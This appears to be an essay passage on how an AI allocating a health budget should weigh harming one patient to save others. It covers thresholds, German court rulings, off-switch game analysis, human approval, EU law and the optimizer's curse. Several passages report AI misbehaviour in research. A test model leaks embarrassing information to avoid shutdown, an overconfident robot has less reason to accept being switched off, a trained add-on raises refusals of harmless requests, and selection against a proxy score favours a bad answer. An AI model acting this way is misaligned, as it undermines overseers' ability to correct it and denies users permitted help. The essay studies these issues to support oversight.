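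The remaining option is to set a threshold. Suppose it is permissible to shoot a skier who is at least 95% likely to be guilty. Two skiers are each threatening a different group, and each is 96% likely to be guilty, independently of the other. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%, so shooting both has about an 8% chance of killing someone innocent. The threshold therefore forbids shooting both, even though it permits each shot. The conflict gets worse as the number of shots grows. After 17, the chance of having killed at least one innocent person is about 50%.

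Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. The ban exists to protect individuals, and each skier can demand only that nobody shoots *him* unless he is very likely to be guilty. The risk to the other skier doesn't strengthen his complaint. This reply removes the contradiction and follows naturally from the separateness of persons. It also means that a system that made 10,000 such decisions could kill about 400 innocent people without breaking the rule. An absolutist who accepts that result accepts a fairly predictable number of innocent deaths, as long as nobody knows in advance who will die.

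A later answer derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some. Suppose the best result is doing the right thing, the next best is failing to stop a murderer, and the worst is killing an innocent person. If the skier is at least 50% likely to be innocent, holding fire dominates shooting, because it is at least as likely to be right and can't lead to the worst result. This holds however much worse that result is. The principle also treats the two skiers consistently, because shooting both is 92% likely to be exactly right, more than any other choice. But it doesn't settle the case where a skier is 40% likely to be innocent, and few absolutists would be happy to leave that case open.

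The budget patient will almost certainly die if the payments stop. The uncertainty is about whether stopping them counts as killing him or as no longer saving him, and more medical data won't settle that. If it counts as no longer saving him, a ban on killing doesn't protect him.

### Threshold deontology

Many deontologists are unwilling to let a whole city die to avoid killing one person. Threshold deontology forbids killing an innocent person until the stakes reach some level, above which the consequences determine whether it is permissible. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save 900 people but may be permissible to save 1,100.

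Critics say that any such number is arbitrary. It also has odd effects. If the threshold is 1,000, nobody may kill one person to save 999, but if one more person wanders into danger, the killing becomes permissible. The 999 can then be saved only because someone else is in danger too. Defenders reply that many real distinctions have no exact boundary. Some people are tall, though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. That is a fair answer for a person using judgement, but it is less useful for an AI, which needs a number or some rule for when to stop and ask.

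In a choice about one death, a threshold of 30 lives gives the same decisions as a harm weight of 30, so the charge of arbitrariness applies to both. A threshold also leaves open how sure the decision-maker must be that the gain will reach it. Suppose the threshold is 20 lives, and a plan that kills one patient has a 25% chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected gain of 25 lives meets the threshold, but there is a 75% chance that the patient dies and nobody is saved. A deontologist who thinks that only a real emergency lifts the ban on killing should require confidence that the gain will actually reach 20 lives, and must therefore still choose a confidence level.

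### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

In 2006, Germany's constitutional court considered whether to ban the state from shooting down planes used as weapons. The year before, parliament had authorized the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if attackers apparently meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them. Lawmakers had in mind the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a man who circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft in January 2003 and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed peacefully.

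The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the law void for two reasons. The federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way, and the law violated human dignity, which the constitution treats as inviolable. By shooting down the plane, the state would treat the passengers as "mere objects" in an operation to save others. The judges did not consider how many people the operation might save. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may do so only by constitutional means.

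The judges discussed uncertainty at length. A pilots' association told them that fighter pilots get only vague information about what is happening on board, even in ideal weather, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew union added that the situation could change within seconds. The judges found these accounts plausible. They held that a law allowing the deliberate killing of innocent passengers was inconceivable, "especially when such uncertainties exist".

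The word "especially" suggests that the ban doesn't depend on the uncertainty. The court's answer to the argument that the passengers "are doomed anyway" supports this reading. It held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and only then added that nobody could usually be sure the passengers were doomed. The court would therefore have struck down the law even if better information had been available.

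Uncertainty mattered much less if only attackers were on board. The court then had no objection on grounds of dignity, even though the air force could still be mistaken about their intentions. People who don't mean to attack can show it by turning away or landing, so the risk of a mistake falls on them, whereas passengers can do nothing to prevent one. The court thus made the required certainty depend partly on who created the danger and who could end it, and the budget patient fits neither description.

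The court left open whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state itself, so even this ban may have a threshold. The ruling concerned killing by the state, whereas deciding which treatments to fund looks more like deciding how to protect life, where the Federal Constitutional Court gave authorities wide discretion. The region also needs only the money, not the patient's death, and would be glad if he survived without the drug.

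### The German rules for automated cars

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by a former judge of the same court, tried to apply this reasoning to software. Its rules put human life ahead of property and animals. They prohibit choosing between victims by age, sex or physical condition and "offsetting" victims against one another, and they bar people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing those who don't. The commission thought programmers couldn't standardize genuine choices between one life and another. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame, and a court can weigh the circumstances afterwards, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance.

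Yet under the same rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciled these positions by arguing that if a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in the interest of even the eventual victims before anyone knows who they will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk.

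The commission could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It also refused to conclude from the vaccination argument that a car may kill one person to save several. But a car programmed to minimize deaths will sometimes steer towards one person instead of three, and it is difficult to see how a programmer could then follow both rules.

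An AI that allocated the region's health budget would face the same tension. If it set a funding rule before anyone was ill, it could claim that the rule lowered everyone's risk. But if it proposed to stop a particular patient's drug to save three other people, it would be offsetting harm to that patient with benefits to others.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists think that people who hold these views confuse how visible a loss is with how much it matters. The women whom screening would save are separate persons too. Counting one woman's claim as only one in 20,000 reflects what the region knew about her, and doesn't make her death any less bad. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) also argues against the idea that trades make sense only within a single life. He imagines series of possible situations in which one person changes by tiny steps into another. If a trade is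 reasonable when the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit, it is hard to say at which step it stops being reasonable.

The reply is strongest when people choose a rule before they know who will need it. Suppose that each of the 30,000 residents has an equal chance of getting the patient's disease. Paying for the drug then lowers everyone's risk of death by one in 30,000, and screening lowers it by one in 20,000. An ex ante contractualist should choose screening, because it is in each person's interest. The ex post objection about Adam and Bill doesn't apply, because the worst outcome under both rules is death and screening leads to fewer deaths on average. A region that agrees to this rule but makes an exception for each patient who needs the drug will lose the benefit of the rule, because there will always be such a patient.

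Defenders of the view that some harms cannot be justified by expected benefit still allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. Frick does so at 20 expected deaths, threshold deontologists do so at some point, and the German court left open the possibility. A consequentialist can fairly say they all agree that enough benefit can justify such harms and disagree only about how much is enough.

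The hijacked plane shows both the force of this reply and its danger. Suppose the plane has 200 people on board and may be heading for a stadium with 10,000 inside. If the attack is real and nobody shoots, all 10,200 die. Under the break-even rule, the air force should shoot if the chance of an attack is above about 2%. When an attack is nearly certain, that looks right to many people, because the passengers would lose only minutes of life. But at 3%, 97 out of 100 such orders would kill 200 people on a plane that was not going to hit anything, as might have happened if the man over Frankfurt had been flying an airliner. Consequentialists can also count the harm from public fear and from officials who overestimate threats, and may well arrive at a much higher threshold. But someone would have to estimate that harm, and it may be the same officials who overestimate threats.

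The argument from equal prospects also fits the budget patient less well than it seems. If his disease is inherited, he never had the same prospects as his neighbours, so he is more like one of the 1,000 known children for whom vaccine 3 doesn't work. The region also never adopted a rule against paying for drugs like his. It started paying, and he is alive because of it. It could announce a new rule for future patients and defend it as in nearly everyone's interest. But stopping his drug now because he would once have agreed to such a rule relies on consent he never gave. The German government's supporters made a similar argument about people who board planes, and the court called it an "entirely preposterous fiction".

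## The view that a human must approve the decision

Whichever threshold the region adopts, someone or something has to judge whether a plan meets it. Supporters of human sign-off think an AI should never make that judgement alone when the plan would kill or seriously harm somebody. A human reviewer may know something the AI doesn't, and the AI may be wrong in ways it can't detect. They also think a decision to let a patient die belongs to someone who has the authority to make it and must answer for it. These reasons can favour different reviewers, since a local cancer surgeon might be the best-informed person in the region but have no say over its budget.

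### What a better-informed reviewer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an AI built to serve a human has reason to wait for her approval. A robot is considering an action whose value to her, U, is uncertain. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields zero.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields zero.

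If she allows the action exactly when U is above zero, waiting is never worse on average than either alternative, and it is better whenever the action could turn out good or bad. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good, though the advantage is then small.

In the paper, the robot is unsure what the human wants. The same arithmetic applies when the AI is unsure of the facts and she knows them. The screening plan has a corrected gain of 1.5 lives and costs the patient's life, so its net benefit averages 0.5 lives. The assumptions that halved the raw estimate also imply a standard deviation of about 1.41 lives around that average. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 36% chance that the plan does more harm than good. A reviewer who knew the true effect would block it in those cases, and the expected benefit would be

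μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ) = 0.5 × 0.64 + 1.41 × 0.37 ≈ 0.85

Here μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and φ is the curve's height at that point. Over 100 independent decisions like this one, the reviewer would raise the expected net gain from 50 lives to 85.

A reviewer who sees only the AI's report can't improve on the AI's decisions. At best, she approves every plan with a positive estimate, which the AI would have done without her. If she rejected one plan in five at random, the expected benefit would fall from 0.5 lives to 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch pressed at random to a lightning strike.

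Since nobody in the region knows the true effect, 0.85 is an upper limit. A reviewer whose separate evidence was as good as the region's records would bring the figure to about 0.63. Sometimes a single fact would help more. Suppose again that there is a one in five chance that the new surgeon accounts for the whole fall in deaths, so that screening would save nobody. Acting at once has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 lives. If a hospital manager can say whether the surgeon is the explanation, the region can drop the plan if he is, and the expected benefit doubles to 0.4.

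Real reviewers also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They model a fallible reviewer as someone who lets an action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes, most of them in cases where little is at stake. For the screening plan, review stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 2. A reviewer like that would approve 27% of plans that cost two lives on balance and reject 27% of plans that save two. A less reliable one would do more harm than good.

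The case for waiting also weakens as the AI's reported uncertainty shrinks. With a standard deviation of 0.2 lives instead of 1.41, even an all-knowing reviewer would add less than a thousandth of a life. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too certain of what a human wants, and knows that she is irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off. An AI with no record of the surgeon could report a small uncertainty and calculate that review was pointless, even though a phone call to the hospital would have exposed the error. So the AI's confidence shouldn't allow it to waive the approval rule.

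### Protection against the system's own error

Suppose only one in 100 proposals to sacrifice a patient for others is justified. The true figure could well be that low, because a health budget usually contains something less valuable to cut than a drug that keeps a person alive. Suppose also that the AI approves every justified proposal and 5% of the rest. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals, first with the AI alone and then with human reviewers who are just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent.

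| Who must approve | Justified proposals approved | Unjustified proposals approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| AI and one reviewer | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| AI and two reviewers | 100 | 1 | 99% |

If there are 100 bad proposals for every good one, an AI that approves every good proposal and rejects 95% of the bad ones will be wrong in five out of six of its approvals. To be right in 95% of its approvals without human help, it could approve only about one in 1,900 bad proposals.

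Supporters of expected value can correctly reply that the AI should include the base rate in its calculation. With these figures, acting on its approvals does good overall only if each justified plan saves about five times as many lives, on balance, as each unjustified one costs. But the region would need to know how often such proposals are justified, and it could learn that only from past proposals whose true effects someone has established.

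Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, made a related argument about people in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He wrote that evolution has left humans prone to sincere but mistaken beliefs that they should seize power or hurt others for the common good. Someone who concludes that she ought to harm an innocent person for the greater good should therefore distrust the conclusion. She will do better by following a flat rule against such acts, even if a few exceptions would be justified. In terms of the table, most such conclusions are false alarms, and the person who reaches one can't tell whether hers is a false alarm.

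Yudkowsky confined the argument to humans and thought a well-designed AI might not need the rule. But even an AI without selfish motives can make this kind of error, because the optimizer's curse alone can make it overrate the plan it puts forward. Requiring human approval is a milder remedy than Yudkowsky's rule, because the plan can still go ahead if someone who doesn't share the AI's error approves it.

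Human approval helps much less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI. A reviewer who reads the AI's summary of the same misleading records will probably approve many of the same bad plans. If she let through half of the 495 bad plans, only 29% of the final approvals would be right. She also has the human weaknesses Yudkowsky described, which matter if her own department would get the money.

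### Authority and accountability

Some supporters of sign-off would want a person to decide even if the AI were more accurate than any official, because part of the decision isn't a matter of accuracy. For example, nobody can work out from records how large the harm weight should be. If an official chooses it, the people affected can ask for her reasons, and they may be able to sue her or vote her out. John Kitzhaber was still discussing Oregon's transplant cut with a newspaper almost 40 years later.

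This is a better argument for letting people set the rule than for making them approve each case. If an elected council debated the harm weight and settled on 1.5, the AI would have the council's authority when it applied that figure. Defenders of case-by-case approval can answer that the council never considered this patient, and that nobody writing a rule can foresee every case. But approval can be a formality. An official who has two minutes for each proposal and no means of investigating it would take the blame for a decision the AI had in effect already made.

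Human approval does not make an act permissible. The German law on shooting down hijacked planes required an order from the defence minister, but the constitutional court still struck it down. A reviewer in the region would still have to decide whether the patient's claim can be outweighed and, if so, how sure she should be that it is.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential services, including healthcare, so an AI that proposed to end a patient's treatment would probably qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias,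 the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance, so the region might comply by giving a trained employee the power to stop the system, even if she never looked at this patient's case. Article 14 does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

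These duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

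Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

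The wording may change, because the European Commission has proposed a new version that says when fully automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, returned to describing a right. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the institutions could start only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

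The budget patient could use Article 22 to challenge a fully automated decision to stop his drug, but the article would hardly help a woman with an undetected cancer challenge a decision to keep paying for it, because nobody has made a decision about her.

### Developers' written rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says they should consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. It advises special caution before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says models should act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Neither document sets a numerical threshold for how sure a model must be before it harms one person to help others.

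A written rule helps only if the model follows it. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested two ways of applying Claude's constitution to other, much smaller models. In the first, they put a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions. In the second, they trained a small add-on on about 18,000 synthetic stories and advice transcripts based on the constitution, then subtracted the effects of a similar add-on trained on a handbook with no ethical content. In one test, the model could use simulated email to leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The trained add-on almost eliminated leaks. On a broader set of misconduct tests, the written summary made no significant difference.

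Instructions also became less effective the further they were from the request. When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted long passages from old books between the instructions and a harmful request, the model eventually resisted less well than it did with no instructions. The trained add-on kept working, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The tests didn't cover decisions like the region's, but they suggest that instructing the AI to ask before stopping a patient's drug isn't a safe substitute for a payment system that can't stop the money without a signature.

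### Which decisions need a signature

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate of this kind. It blocks some actions unconditionally, lets low-risk ones through, and sends everything else to a human. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. This is meant to avoid approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them by reflex.

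Reviewing only the proposals that threaten severe or irreversible harm can save a lot of time. If the region's AI makes 10,000 proposals a year and an official spends ten minutes on each, she needs about 1,670 hours. If only 200 of them threaten such harm, she could spend eight hours on each of those, enough to call the hospital and ask about the surgeon, and still need slightly less time in total.

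The sorting can go wrong, particularly if the AI does it. A plan to lengthen waiting times by a day looks minor and easy to reverse, but 50 such plans could kill someone even though no human reviewed any of them. Huang and Zhou suggest nested limits for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. The region could cap the total the AI may move in a year without approval.

A second reviewer makes sense for the gravest decisions. In the table above, adding one raises the share of approvals that are correct from 80% to 99%. But the table assumes that reviewers never reject a justified plan. If each mistakenly rejected 10% of justified plans, two reviewers would approve only 81 of the 100. The second reviewer should also decide before hearing the first one's view, since otherwise their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

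A right of appeal takes less human time than approving every decision, because a human reviews only the contested cases. It can also bring in new information. The patient's doctor, for example, might know of a cheaper drug that would keep him alive and save most of the money. But an appeal is useless to him unless the payments continue until someone has heard it. Appeals also favour known victims, because the people whom screening would save don't know who they are and so can't appeal.

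### The cost of waiting

People may die while a reviewer decides. Suppose the 1.5 lives that screening would save are spread evenly over a year, and the region never makes up for lost time. Each month of delay then loses about 0.125 lives. A reviewer who knew the true effect would add 0.35 lives, so waiting for her would be worthwhile if she took less than about three months. For a reviewer with separate evidence as good as the region's own, the limit is about one month. Asking the hospital about the surgeon adds 0.2 lives and might take a day, in which less than 0.01 lives would be lost.

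By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who has only the AI's report doesn't justify any delay. If she is there because someone must be answerable for the decision, she should have a deadline and the power to ask for more evidence. The region would also have to decide what happens if she misses the deadline, perhaps because she is on holiday. The patient could lose his drug if the plan then went ahead automatically, and the women who needed screening could lose it if the plan lapsed. Passing the case to a second official would avoid both outcomes.

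Some emergencies, such as a hijacked plane, leave no time for human approval. The region can wait a few days for it, because the patient is stable on his drug.

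## How much choosing the best-looking plan inflates its estimate

Apart from an outright ban, every rule for stopping the patient's drug depends on the estimate that screening would save three lives. The region is considering this estimate because it was the highest of ten. Choosing the highest makes it too high on average, even if all ten estimates were unbiased (their errors would average zero over many repetitions). Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse.

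### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose the region compares the same ten plans many times, with fresh records each time. One plan is truly the best, and its estimate is right on average. The winning estimate is always at least as high as that plan's estimate, so its average is at least the best plan's true value. But the winning plan is often worth less than the best one, because a weaker plan can win by luck. So the winning estimate is, on average, higher than the true value of the plan that won, unless the same plan wins every time.

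The gap is largest when the options are equally good. If three options are all worth nothing and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard errors above zero. With ten options, the average is 1.54, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of around two for 30. The region's standard error is two lives, so the highest estimate among ten worthless plans would average about 3.1 lives. A worthless plan tested on its own would have an estimate of at least three lives only 7% of the time, but the best of ten would do so about half the time. The region's result is therefore what it should expect if none of its plans would save anyone.

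Real differences between the options reduce the gap, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they said an error in their simulation had understated the curse. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, rather than the original 0.22. At two standard errors apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. If the region's three plans truly saved zero, two and four lives, they would be one standard error apart. The region would pick the best plan 73% of the time, and the chosen plan would save about 1.1 fewer lives than estimated, on average.

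The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post that the curse doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. The plan with the highest estimate may still be the best one, and the mistake is to believe the estimate. That is reassuring for someone who must pick one of the ten plans, but the region can also keep the patient on his drug, whose value it knows almost exactly. An inflated estimate can therefore lead it to stop his treatment for a plan that saves fewer lives.

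The curse can also make a worse plan look best if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60, so someone who chose that box would get 45 coins instead of 50.

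### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage corrects for this by using what the region knew about such plans beforehand. Suppose the true gains of plans like these average m lives, with a standard deviation of s. This is the prior. Each estimate adds an error with a standard deviation of e, the standard error. Errors are unrelated to the true gains, so the variance of the estimates is s² + e², and only s² of it reflects real differences. If both follow a bell curve, the same share of any estimate's distance from m is real on average:

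corrected estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

With m at zero and e at two lives, the share is one half if s is two and one fifth if s is one. These shares give the earlier figures of 1.5 and 0.6 lives. With these values of m and e, the plan passes only if s is above about 1.4 lives. If such plans instead average a net loss of one life, so that m is −1, the corrected estimate is exactly one life when s is two, and the plan only breaks even.

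The formula amounts to a margin on the raw estimate. With m at zero, the corrected gain exceeds one life when

estimate > 1 + e²/s²

That means the raw estimate must exceed two lives if s is two, and five lives if s is one. A region that used the 95% lower bound, which sets a threshold of 4.3 lives, would in effect assume that such plans typically save or lose about 1.1 lives, whether or not they do. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that a test at a fixed level sets the same threshold however good or varied the proposals are.

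With a correct prior, the region doesn't have to correct again for having compared ten plans. If s is two, the best of ten estimates averages about 4.4 lives and the best of 100 about 7.1, but in both cases the true effect averages half the estimate. An estimate of three should therefore become 1.5 however many plans it beat. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for selection among different proposals, with an exception for a single proposal tested repeatedly. If the region's analysts had run the screening calculation in ten ways and passed on only the highest answer, shrinking that answer as though it were the only one would not be enough.

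### Thresholds inflate estimates too

Even a region that never ranks its plans will overestimate the ones it accepts if it adopts whatever passes a threshold. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer’s Curse*, calls this the satisficer's curse and considers it more general than the optimizer's curse. For a plan with a true gain of θ and a threshold of k on the raw estimate, the average exaggeration among estimates that pass is

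e × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − θ) / e

As before, φ is the height of the bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table applies the formula with a standard error of two lives.

| True lives saved | Rule | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate above 1 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 95% lower bound above 1 | 5% | 5.1 |
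| 3 | Estimate above 1 | 84% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 95% lower bound above 1 | 26% | 5.5 |

The margin blocks most break-even plans, but the plans that pass have more exaggerated estimates. A break-even plan that passes looks almost as good as one that saves three lives. A region that uses a margin should therefore still shrink the estimates before reporting how many lives it expects to save or ranking the approved plans.

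### Inflation in repeated decisions

Technology companies have the best data on this, because they run thousands of A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In 2023, a marketing study based on 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, thought the figure implausible and repeated the test on three websites, each with about two million users or more. They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

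That claim was extreme, but other claimed effects have also shrunk when retested. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of four popular design changes, including the rounded buttons. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

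Estimates behind ordinary company decisions seem less inflated, though still by a lot. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* applied shrinkage to the features that met Amazon's launch criteria in 2023, and their total estimated benefit fell by nearly 60%. One product group kept 58% of its estimated benefit and another kept 20%, so a manager who allocated money according to the raw figures would have favoured the wrong teams. These figures depend on Kessler's prior, since Amazon did not rerun the tests. Mudd and colleagues could check their corrected estimates against 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the second result with an average error 12% smaller than that of the raw estimate. A version that shrinks extreme results less had an error 21% smaller than the raw estimate's.

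Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that running more tests of the same small size doesn't remove the bias, but only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. In 123 past Netflix tests, they picked each winner using part of the test's data and measured its benefit using the rest. One launch rule had looked far better than another in the raw figures, but the two looked similar after this correction.

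Splitting the data can fail when a model has to fill in outcomes that nobody observed. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no method could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. Estimates from a standard method still showed gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% estimated in published studies of real refugees. The published gains may be real, and one of the original teams has since estimated them without using such a model. But of 55 papers in a leading management journal that reported gains from a data-driven policy, 53 used methods with this weakness.

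Even a model that is accurate on average can badly overestimate the plan it ranks best, because choosing the highest estimate favors plans the model overestimates. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily to 10 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited randomized data has a typical error of only about 0.6, but it predicts that the maximum dose is best, with a benefit of 9.95, when the true benefit there is zero. A second sample would produce the same line and so appear to confirm the wrong prediction.

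AI systems that improve themselves make this kind of choice repeatedly. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. They then scored the final instructions on 600 questions that had played no part in the selection. With 16 test questions, the final instructions' score on the test set was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256, it was one to five points too high. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

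### What a wrong prior costs

Shrinkage is only as good as its prior. Whether this justifies an extra margin depends on which way the prior is likely to be wrong. Suppose the region considers 100 separate plans, each of which would kill one person, and the true gains average zero. The table shows the average net lives saved if the region sets its threshold by assuming a particular spread of true gains, both when that assumption is right and when it is wrong.

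| Real spread | Region assumes two lives (estimate must exceed 2) | Region assumes one life (estimate must exceed 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two lives | 20.0 saved | 8.0 saved |
| One life | 6.6 lost | 0.2 saved |

Assuming too wide a spread leads the region to approve plans that kill more people than they save. Assuming too narrow a spread makes it miss good plans, which loses more lives here, 12 compared with about seven. If both spreads are equally likely, the looser threshold is better. Someone who gives extra weight to harm could still choose the stricter threshold, but because of that weight rather than uncertainty about the prior.

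Simulations also show that shrinkage can be too cautious. Kessler found that the shrunken estimate was less biased than the raw one unless the real spread was more than twice what the company had assumed. Beyond that, shrinkage cut estimates too much, and an extra margin would have made the underestimate worse. Mudd and colleagues found the same problem when they assumed that effects averaged zero but the true average was well above zero.

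Hu and Tang's experiments suggest an error in the other direction. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the models' proposals improved on the current instructions, and the average proposal made them worse, so a prior centred on zero would be too generous for a system like that. In theory, the remedy is to lower the prior average, which raises the threshold. But none of the stricter rules they tested, including one with a prior from earlier runs, did better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. This may be because instructions chosen partly by luck have an inflated score, and having to beat that score gives later proposals an unintended margin to clear. Hu and Tang did not establish that this was the cause.

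If the region is unsure of the spread, it can include that uncertainty in the prior, and the number of plans compared then matters. Suppose spreads of one and two lives seem equally likely. If screening were the only plan examined, an estimate of three lives would be corrected to about 1.07, and the plan would just pass. If three were the best of ten estimates, it would be corrected to about 0.95, and the plan would fail, because a best estimate that low is more likely if the spread is one life than if it is two. This doesn't contradict the proof by Mudd and colleagues. The other nine estimates are evidence about the spread, and the region should use them. A flat penalty for having compared ten plans would be a cruder way to make the same adjustment.

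### Extreme estimates

So far, we have assumed that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones practically impossible. Real errors often have heavier tails, so extreme values are much more common. Suppose one estimate in 20 contains a gross error, perhaps because two hospitals counted deaths differently, and these gross errors have a standard deviation of 20 lives. The table compares three corrections that all use a prior centred on zero with a spread of two lives.

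| Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Meta's version | Shrinkage that allows for gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 |

In the last column, a plan with a higher estimate can be a worse choice. The region should accept a plan with an estimate of six lives but reject one with an estimate of 12, because an estimate of 12 is much more likely to be a gross error than a real success. A confidence margin wouldn't rule out the second plan. With a standard error of two, its 95% lower bound is 8.7 lives, far above the one life it would take.

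The version that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta does the opposite and leaves extreme estimates almost unchanged. That makes sense if the true effects have heavy tails, so that a few plans really are outstanding. It worked well on Meta's repeated experiments, where random assignment prevents many kinds of large error. Budget records usually don't come from random assignment, so the region should check whether something like hidden confounding explains a very high estimate before it decides which column applies.

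### Searching hard for a high score

An AI could generate millions of plans rather than ten, and score each one with a model trained on past data or human judgements. This score is a proxy for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how this can happen even when the proxy is informative.

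Suppose an AI can give three answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their scores on a proxy for quality are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, but it gives the highest score to the rare answer, which is the worst. A single answer has an average true quality of 0.74. If the AI writes four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because that is usually the better of the two common answers. With 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.47, because the rare answer usually appears at least once and is then selected.

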